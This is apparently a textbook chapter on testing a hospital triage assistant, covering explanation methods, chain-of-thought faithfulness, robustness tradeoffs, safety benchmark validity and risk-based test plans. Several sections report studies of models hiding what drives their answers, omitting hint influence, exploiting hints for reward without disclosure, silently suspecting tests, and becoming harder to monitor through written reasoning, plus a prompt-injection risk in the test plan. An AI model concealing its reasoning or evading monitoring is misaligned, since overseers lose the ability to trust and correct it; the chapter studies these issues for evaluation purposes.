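Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributes to the output. LIME, a method from 2016, makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation, and they describe the model's behavior only for inputs similar to the original.

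SHAP, from 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the n features of the input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The result is the feature's average contribution across all possible orders of adding the features one by one.

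Suppose the assistant scores urgency from 0 to 1, and a message has two features of interest: it mentions chest pain, and the patient wrote it in capital letters.

| Features present | Urgency score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Chest pain only | 0.5 |
| Capital letters only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Chest pain raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and by 0.7 if it is added second (from 0.2 to 0.9), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. Capital letters add 0.1 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, which averages 0.25. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. A written reason that named only chest pain would leave out a feature that accounts for nearly a third of that difference.

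A 30-word message has more than a billion subsets of its words, so SHAP usually estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly. Someone also has to decide what "absent" means, because deleting a word can give different values from replacing it with a neutral one.

Language models can also produce written explanations of their output. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says they write out their reasoning because they can do only so much computation in one step. A model writes down an intermediate result and uses it as input for the next step. Researchers call these notes the chain of thought. Developers read them to catch misbehaviour, although the notes are not a complete record of what happens inside the model.

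Written reasoning can be part of the computation or a justification added to it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that decides the answer passes from the prompt through the written reasoning. If some of that information goes directly from the prompt to the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the text may look plausible without representing the computation. The assistant's one-line reason is especially prone to this problem if the assistant writes it after reaching the verdict.

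A third source of explanations is the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers (activations) it computes as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks each list into a few active features, which researchers then label, for example as "distress". Two practical difficulties, according to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), are that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations and that many of them concern uninteresting matters such as syntax.

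Newer methods produce words directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Even so, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model apparently interpreted a conversation as a test but did not write this in its output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a different technique to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words, including some that never appear in its output.

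### Deleting the cited evidence

If a phrase decided the verdict, removing it should change the verdict. Suppose the hospital takes the 184 messages that the assistant correctly marked urgent in the performance test, deletes the phrase cited in each written reason, and runs them again. Because deleting any text might change the verdict, testers also run each original message with a random phrase of equal length deleted instead. In this invented example, deleting the cited phrase changes 110 verdicts (60%), and deleting a random phrase changes 22 (12%).

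The difference is 88 messages, or 48 percentage points. Even in the least favourable case, in which no message changed under both deletions, the 95% interval is about 38 to 58 points, so the cited phrases clearly matter more than random ones.

The assistant's stated reasons for the 74 messages that stayed urgent may still be the real ones. A patient may mention both chest pain and a numb left arm, and either could be enough to make the message urgent. Suppose the score is 0.1 with neither symptom and 0.9 with one or both. Deleting one symptom leaves the score at 0.9, so the test shows no effect, although that symptom's Shapley value is 0.4. Testers can check for this by deleting both symptoms together.

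A changed verdict can also mislead. The random phrase is often something like "hope you had a nice weekend", whereas the cited phrase is nearly always medical, so the comparison is biased in the assistant's favor. A fairer control would delete a medical phrase that the reason doesn't cite. Deletion can also produce text that no patient would write. Removing "chest pain" from "I have no chest pain but my arm is numb" leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the assistant's training data. Replacing the phrase with another complaint, such as a sore elbow, avoids that.

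The test also cannot detect factors that a stated reason leaves out. If capital letters raised the score too, a reason that cites only chest pain would still pass. Testers therefore have to guess which uncited features might affect the score and change those as well.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automate the guessing. Their system runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, and an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. The agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour, and a separate model judges how well the experiments support its explanation. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return in 26 of 30 runs. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs. A full investigation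 costs about $1 to $2, so a supplier could afford one for every serious mistake the hospital reports.

### Randomizing the model

Some explanation methods produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a simple check for this in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. This erases what the network learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The maps from some methods did change, but those from others, including guided backpropagation, hardly changed and resembled the output of a program that traces edges.

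The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and a standard analysis found a response in its brain. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against a rival hypothesis.

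The hospital can't randomize a model it can access only through a supplier, so it would have to ask the supplier to run this test. A method that fails the test is useless for explaining the model. Passing shows that the method depends on the model, but its explanations may still be wrong.

### Planting a known influence

Testers can introduce a possible cause of a model's answer themselves, rather than guess at one. They add a hint to a question, check whether the answer changes to match it, and read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentions the hint.

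*CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version of this test. It takes only questions that the model answers correctly without help, adds hints that point to a wrong answer, and keeps the questions open-ended so that the model is unlikely to hit on the hinted answer by chance. The score is

cases where the reasoning admits the hint's influence / cases where the answer changed to the hinted one

Suppose the hospital adds "my neighbour is a nurse and thinks this can wait" to the 184 messages. The verdict changes to routine for 40 of them, and the written reason mentions the neighbour in 12 of the 40. The acknowledgement rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. The other 144 messages can't be used to measure faithfulness, because the hint had no visible effect on their verdicts.

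In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on two reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering. It planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that hints that influenced the answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of faithfulness. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

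Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion, roughly as the neighbour's remark does.

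These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a hospital shouldn't compare one supplier's figure with another's unless both used the same classifier.

Young's most relevant result for the nurses is that a keyword search found an acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a nurse who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements, so the hospital should ask its supplier whether the full reasoning can be kept for audits.

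Planted hints are also easier to study than influences that arise on their own. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on a more general set of questions. A supplier could train a model to report when it uses hints without making its other explanations more faithful.

### Which written steps count

A chain of thought may run to hundreds of steps, and most of them may do nothing. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of a step by resampling. They stop the model just before the step, let it finish 50 times, and count the share of runs that reach its original answer. They do the same just after the step. The importance of step a, given the text s before it, is the difference between the two:

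A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V is the share before the step and Q is the share after it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, which left the share unchanged. Later it wrote that the error might be in the position of point A, and the share rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had trouble telling which remark mattered. The language models that Du and colleagues used as judges also had trouble. They beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by noise in the measurements.

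The same experiments suggest that a model's answer is often largely determined before the model writes anything. In a small model, 24% of responses were likely to be right from the first step, and switching on extended reasoning raised that share to 61%. On easier problems, a smaller share of responses contained any step that mattered. Du and colleagues tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, so the proportions may differ for larger models and for medical messages.

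*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines cases in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The step-by-step reasoning stayed very similar and only the final attribution changed, except in GPT-4o, whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), tracks how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Stronger base models and some design changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the study concludes that models will become harder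 to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

This became a public dispute in September 2026 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported that Astra uses a design that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the amount of computation Astra can do in one step is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean it still has to write down much of its reasoning. But OpenAI has reported that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

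### What internal activity can reveal

That last finding appears in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a 3 December statement from Anthropic's interpretability team. The statement adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers have more reason to examine a model's activations if its written reasoning reveals less.

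The team long aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey reports that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to monitor a model by reading its activations. The team also investigates unwanted behaviour by AI systems, such as cyber exploits against real people and systems, because these investigations often depend on knowing what drove the model's decisions. Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

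Cammarata is more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. He blames earlier failures on weak tools and fixable design flaws. In one image model whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, ordinary improvements made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He presents his broader claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what single neurons respond to is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

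Karvonen and colleagues tested that last ability. They showed an AI agent a model's response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders. Agents with these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. Both the cause and the behaviour usually appeared in the tools' output, but a statement explicitly linking them was very rare. The natural language autoencoder's output included one for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

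The result is more convincing because three of the researchers, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, also helped to develop natural language autoencoders. It doesn't contradict the successful audit of Claude Opus 4.6, because a tool can reveal that a model suspects a test without showing which words in the prompt made it suspicious. Editing the message is still the better way to answer the hospital's question of whether chest pain caused this verdict, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

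### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a nurse if it doesn't help her catch the AI's mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues published controlled experiments in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

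Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar the same year in experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Neither experiment involved nurses or today's language models, so the hospital should run its own. It could reuse the 60 planted errors from the safety test, showing one group of nurses the assistant's verdicts with explanations and the other group only the verdicts. If the nurses with explanations corrected 39 errors and the others 45, the explanations might be harmful, although a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be chance with so few errors. The hospital should also count how often nurses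 overrule correct verdicts and ask how confident they feel. Higher confidence without better corrections would be a reason to remove the explanations.

### Whether a proven system needs explaining

Some philosophers and doctors think good evidence of performance makes explanation unnecessary. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, which was responsible because experience and trials had shown what it did. On this view, the hospital should spend its money on a larger trial of the assistant and stop worrying about its reasons. The Swedish breast-screening trial supports the argument because it counted missed cancers, and no account of how the AI system read a scan could have replaced that count.

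A trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. If the lesions in a trial had been marked with ink, the trial would not have revealed the skin-cancer model's reliance on the marks, but a faithful explanation could have. A trial also can't show a patient why her own message waited until Thursday.

London's argument is still persuasive when deciding whether to approve the assistant, because outcomes matter more than reasons there. It is weaker once the hospital changes scanners, opens a new ward or receives a complaint. In the meantime, the hospital could relabel the assistant's "reason" as "symptoms mentioned in this message". A nurse can check that claim against the message in a few seconds, and it is true even if the verdict was not based on those symptoms.

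## How the test areas affect one another and how results are combined

The six areas have separate tests, but all of them test the same model, so a change meant for one area can affect the others. For example, if the supplier trains the hospital assistant on maliciously altered letters, the new version resists more attacks but may also misread more ordinary letters.

Researchers disagree about how separate the areas are. Kowald and colleagues combine robustness with accuracy, and privacy with security, and treat safety as underlying all their requirements. Evidence about links between the areas comes from experiments that change a model and retest it, and from comparisons of many models' scores. The comparisons are weaker evidence of cause, because two scores can rise together without either affecting the other.

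### Protection against attacks can cost accuracy

The best-known conflict, between accuracy and robustness, comes from adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the changed picture correctly. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.2% to 79.6%. Training against a weaker attacker, limited to 2 steps, lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 3 percentage points.

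Researchers call this property adversarial robustness, although in the six-area scheme it belongs under security.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that for some tasks the loss is unavoidable. In their example, a model can use one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time and which the attacker cannot reverse. It can also use many weak clues that together are right more than 99% of the time, but the attacker can reverse all of those with tiny changes. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the model's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

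p/(1 − p) × δ

With p = 0.95 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 19%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Real tasks may not have this structure. Adversarial training even improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were very few training examples. A larger model may also improve both accuracy and robustness. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, while tenfold more training data reduced it by only 3.2%. They concluded that data quality and training design matter more than scale. Researchers are still trying to reconcile accuracy with resistance to attack, for example in *Robust Alignment* (2026).

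### The loss can be uneven

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examines each CIFAR-10 class separately. Every class has the same number of photographs, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences between classes.

| Class | Error, ordinary training | Error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
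| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

With ordinary training, the attack succeeded every time in all four classes. Adversarial training therefore protected the cat class least, and it also reduced that class's accuracy the most.

Errors on cats and cars both roughly tripled, so the wider gap could reflect a general loss of accuracy that adds more errors where they were already common. Xu and colleagues use a mathematical example to show that adversarial training can also shift errors from one class to another. Their example has one compact class and one spread-out class, which is harder to classify. Adversarial training moves the boundary between them towards the harder class, which raises errors on that class and lowers them on the easier one.

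Later methods reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) reports a significant improvement, but *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still calls the fairness of adversarially trained models unsatisfactory. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes a study in which giving some classes more weight during training lowered overall performance.

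The groups in these experiments are kinds of object, not people. But the same kind of training could widen the gap in missed urgent messages if messages from second-language writers are harder for the assistant to process. The hospital would need to repeat its fairness test to find out.

### A fix for one problem can leave others worse

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, did this with four open models of up to 7 billion parameters, using about 100,000 comparisons meant to make a model helpful and harmless. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the method.)

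The models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, and the toxicity of their replies hardly changed. But they leaked 12% more private information, gave 25% fewer correct answers to questions about common misconceptions, and agreed with stereotypes 150% more often. These are relative changes, averaged across the models and two training methods.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the models more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the stereotypes. It might also explain part of the improvement in ethics. In the ethics test, the researchers asked whether each action was against human morality, and the correct answer was always "yes". A model that had only learned to say yes more often would have improved on this test and done worse on the stereotype test.

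The models are small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues expected larger ones to behave similarly but did not test any. Newer comparisons also show areas improving at different rates, though they do not isolate the effect of preference training. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well models apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for capability but 0.09 points lower for avoiding harm.

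On the tasks in *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable computer-using agents tended to be safer, although capability alone did not make them reliably safe. The comparison leaves out runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so it does not show how dependable the agents were overall.

### Some safety scores mostly measure capability

A supplier could report a better safety score just by making its model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how often this might happen. They gave 26 chat models capability tests in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models, and calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety score. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the models in the same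 order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

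About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with model capability. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two US college entrance exams have a correlation of about 0.82. Where the correlation was negative, more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

The correlations also support separating robustness from security, since combining them would hide how differently they relate to ordinary accuracy. Among image classifiers, accuracy on naturally difficult photographs correlated strongly with ordinary accuracy (0.98), while resistance to changes computed to fool the classifier tended to fall as ordinary accuracy rose (−0.42).

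Small choices in scoring can also affect the results. Ren and colleagues found that language models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score, which mixes accuracy with calibration, but 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone. Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score for the predictability part of their reliability total, so some of the small rise in that total may just reflect better accuracy.

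*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly confirms these results. Across 53 models and 56 benchmarks, scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability tests than to scores on other tests with the same label. In one bias test, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. This test is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so the hospital should ask its supplier which test a claim of low bias is based on.

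Desai and colleagues also found that tests scored the same way, such as by a language model, often agreed with one another more than tests of the same property did. Some of the correlation between two areas may therefore come from the grader.

Other safety properties are clearly distinct. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. A single safety ability explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and avoiding harm that depends on context. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, and stricter models refused more harmless requests.

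A model can even look safe because it is weak. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. One benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that is not capable enough to finish gets a good safety score. Llama-3.1-8B scored best on this benchmark. It was also the worst at recognising harmless records of agents' actions as harmless, getting only 4% of them right.

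Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. These two abilities appeared to conflict strongly across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship disappeared across 18 models (+0.02). A hospital that compares three or four assistants therefore cannot learn from their scores whether safety and performance conflict in general.

### Whether accuracy and interpretability must conflict

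NIST says organisations might have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, but it gives no measurements. A hypothetical example is a checklist of ten symptoms, which is much easier to follow than a model with billions of parameters but would miss a patient who described a heart attack in an unusual way.

A simple model loses little performance if its few inputs contain most of the useful information. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that this is common when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Free-text messages are a harder case. The supplier can measure the difference in performance by also building a simple model and testing both models on the same held-out messages.

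Explaining a complex model after training need not reduce its accuracy, because deletion tests and similar methods leave the model unchanged. Explanations can also improve accuracy in use by revealing shortcuts that developers can then remove, such as a model's reliance on ink marks around skin lesions.

Tsipras and colleagues found a link between security and interpretability when they mapped which pixels most affected a network's error. The maps looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of objects for adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on ordinary photographs. Both differences came from training the networks to resist attacks, not from trying to make them understandable.

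### What to retest after a change

When the supplier changes the assistant to improve it in one test area, the hospital needs to retest the others. If an update makes the assistant refuse more harmful requests, testers should also check that it still answers harmless ones. If an update adds adversarial training, they should repeat the performance test and compare sensitivity between groups.

Testers cannot combine results from different versions of a system into an overall pass. Suppose version 1 passes the fairness test but fails the security test, and version 2 fixes the security problem. The hospital has no evidence that either version meets both requirements, because version 1 failed the security test and version 2 has not been tested for fairness.

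### Averages, minimums and profiles

Once the hospital has results for a single version in all six areas, it can calculate a weighted average, require a minimum in each area, or publish a profile that lists the results without a total. The table compares two invented assistants, with each area's result converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 96 | 86 |
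| Fairness | 90 | 84 |
| Robustness | 88 | 80 |
| Safety | 92 | 88 |
| Security | 40 | 82 |
| Explainability | 80 | 72 |
| Average with equal weights | 81 | 82 |
| Average with half the weight on performance | 87 | 83.6 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 72 |

With equal weights, B is slightly ahead. If performance gets half the weight and the other areas get a tenth each, A is well ahead, but its total of 87 doesn't show that attackers can defeat it. A overtakes B once performance gets more than about 24% of the weight, with the rest shared equally. Reasonable people could easily disagree about the weights by enough to change the order.

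Averaging the scores lets a gain in one area offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. If performance has half the weight and security a tenth, one extra point for performance makes up for five lost points for security, which few hospitals would knowingly accept.

Converting results to a common scale is another hidden choice. If an attack succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, the hospital could give the assistant a security score of 98, because 98% of attempts fail, or 13, because the assistant has a 13% chance of withstanding 100 attempts. If all six areas have equal weight, that choice changes the average by 14 points. Overlapping tests also distort the total. If the safety and fairness scores both mainly reflect capability, capability gets more weight than the hospital intended.

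Setting a minimum score for each area prevents a high score in one from making up for a dangerously low score in another. If the hospital requires at least 70 in every area, A fails and B passes. This fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". NIST adds that not every characteristic matters equally in every setting, so the minimums can differ between areas.

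Requiring a minimum score on every test has drawbacks too. An assistant with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 74% chance of passing them all, so a good assistant will sometimes fail by bad luck. Larger tests reduce that risk. Minimum scores also provide no way to rank two assistants that both pass.

A profile keeps the most information and can show a confidence interval for each result, but it leaves readers to decide how much weight to give each area. One manager may look mainly at performance and another at security, and neither has to state their weighting.

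### Why one research team left safety out of its total

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, so that no improvement elsewhere can offset a decline in it.

Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. The most serious violations have a severity of 1, so an agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and commits no other violations scores 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, adding safety to their equally weighted average would raise its total from 0.80 to about 0.85, despite the catastrophic failures.

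Even the safety score alone combines different risks. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report the frequency and severity of violations separately.

### The case for a single score

A hospital that has to choose one assistant will combine the results somehow, even if it never calculates a total. If it publishes the weight it gives each result, patients, nurses and managers can see its priorities and challenge them. A total also makes it easier to compare many systems, which is why Rabanser and colleagues calculate one for the rest of their measures.

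Results from the test areas can be added into a total even though the areas measure different things. Doctors use the Apgar score to sum up a newborn's condition by adding points for five signs, including heartbeat and breathing, and Desai and colleagues cite it as a composite whose parts need not be correlated. The more serious objection to a total for the assistant is that good results in one area can offset an unacceptable result in another.

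The hospital can avoid that by applying the minimums first and using a total only to rank the assistants that pass. It should choose the weights before it sees the results, publish the profile next to the total, and recalculate the ranking with somewhat different weights. If a small change in the weights reverses the order, the hospital can't choose by the total alone and has to decide which differences in the profile matter most to its patients.

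## Turning risks into a test plan

The hospital could run far more tests than it has staff for. To choose among them, testers can use risk-based testing, in which they list possible failures, rate each one, and test for the worst first. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues recommend this method for every system, with or without AI, and say that most regulatory frameworks for AI require a risk-based approach.

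### From intended use to stopping rules

The hospital starts by writing down the assistant's intended use. The assistant will sort written messages and scanned letters from adult patients and book their appointments, and nurses will check its routine verdicts within an hour. The test results will apply only to that use, so the hospital will need a new plan if it later opens a children's ward.

Next, staff list possible failures in each of the six areas. People with different jobs should take part, because a receptionist may know that some letters arrive upside down and a nurse may know which patients play down their pain. The staff then rate each failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The top three impact levels below roughly follow the NHS scale from safety testing.

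| Rating | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once a year | Inconvenience |
| 2 | 1 to 11 times a year | Delayed treatment or slight injury |
| 3 | 12 to 51 times a year | Severe injury with quick recovery |
| 4 | 52 to 364 times a year | One death or permanent injury |
| 5 | At least 365 times a year | Several deaths |

Multiplying the two ratings gives a risk score between 1 and 25. For each failure the staff decide to test for, they choose a test that could reveal it, set the acceptance threshold, and name the people and data the test needs.

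They also decide when to stop. To keep its whole confidence interval above 90% in the performance test, the assistant can miss at most 69 of 865 urgent messages. The nurses can stop at the 70th miss, because the assistant can no longer pass. They shouldn't stop early just because the results look good, since a lucky start could pass a poor assistant.

Here is a one-page plan with invented ratings and thresholds.

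| Failure | Risk score (likelihood × impact) | Test | Threshold | Tester | Retest trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance:** misses an urgent message | 5 × 2 = 10 | 8,650 random messages, including about 865 urgent ones | Whole 95% interval for sensitivity above 90% | Quality team, with nurses as labellers | New model version or changed instructions |
| **Fairness:** misses more urgent messages from second-language writers | 4 × 2 = 8 | 460 urgent messages from each group | Whole 95% interval for the gap below 5 points | Quality team and an interpreter | New model version or a change in the patient population |
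| **Robustness:** double-books patients when the database returns an incomplete list | 3 × 2 = 6 | 100 different calendars with missing entries | No double booking without a warning to staff | Hospital IT staff | Change to the booking system |
| **Safety:** marks a life-threatening emergency routine, and no nurse notices in time | 2 × 4 = 8 | 300 different scenarios, with nurses working as usual | No such failure | Emergency doctors | New model version or changed nursing hours |
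| **Security:** obeys a hidden instruction to cancel many operations | 1 × 5 = 5 | Ten days of adaptive attacks | No unauthorised cancellation | Outside specialists | New tool, new permission or newly published attack |
| **Explainability:** gives a false reason that leads a nurse to accept a wrong verdict | 3 × 2 = 6 | Delete the cited phrase, or another medical phrase, from 184 urgent messages | Whole 95% interval for the difference in changed verdicts above 30 points | Supplier, with a nurse checking the edits | New model version or a new format for the reasons |

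Some of these ratings come from earlier results. The assistant missed 8% of urgent messages. If a tenth of the hospital's 200,000 messages a year are urgent, it will miss about 1,600, or more than four a day. The safety rating uses the earlier estimate that four of 200 emergencies a year would get past both the assistant and the nurses.

That estimate also predicts the result of the safety test. If 2% of emergencies go unnoticed, the chance of completing 300 scenarios without a miss is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The assistant will almost certainly fail, so the hospital should add another safeguard before paying doctors to run the test.

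### Two guides for AI testers

The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 standards define processes, documents and test design techniques for any kind of software. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), explains how to apply them to AI. It uses the risks of an AI system, and of its development and maintenance, to identify suitable tests. It also adds detail for AI to techniques that the general standards already describe.

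ISO/IEC put the final draft to a vote in June 2025. According to its contents list, the additions include specialist tests for data quality and for AI models, specialist measures of test coverage, and an example risk assessment. The hospital can keep using the general standards' templates for its test documents.

The syllabus by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, which the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) released in April 2026, sorts machine-learning risks by where they arise, though it says there is no standard way to sort them.

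| Where the risk arises | Example for the hospital assistant | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The training data contain few messages from second-language writers | Compare the data with the hospital's patients |
| Model | A slightly altered letter fools the assistant | Adversarial testing |
| Development | The supplier chose an unsuitable algorithm | Review the choice of algorithm |

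Sorting risks this way helps the hospital find the cause of a failure. If the training data caused a gap between groups, the supplier could have found the problem before training the model.

The development category also includes choosing a poor way to evaluate the model, so a bad test plan is a risk too. An urgent queue that nobody reads at night doesn't fit naturally into any of the three categories. The syllabus adds conventional tests of the complete system, and the hospital should include its staff in those tests.

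### Good and bad thresholds

The syllabus gives sample acceptance criteria, some of which are much easier to test than others. One requires a security alert system to respond within one second during a 30-second loss of connection to its central database. This is a good threshold because it specifies the measure, the limit and the conditions. Another requires a farm control system to notify the farmer when its visual performance falls by more than 30%, and to shut down if the fall exceeds 50% and the farmer has not responded. Having two limits gives the farmer time to act before the system shuts down.

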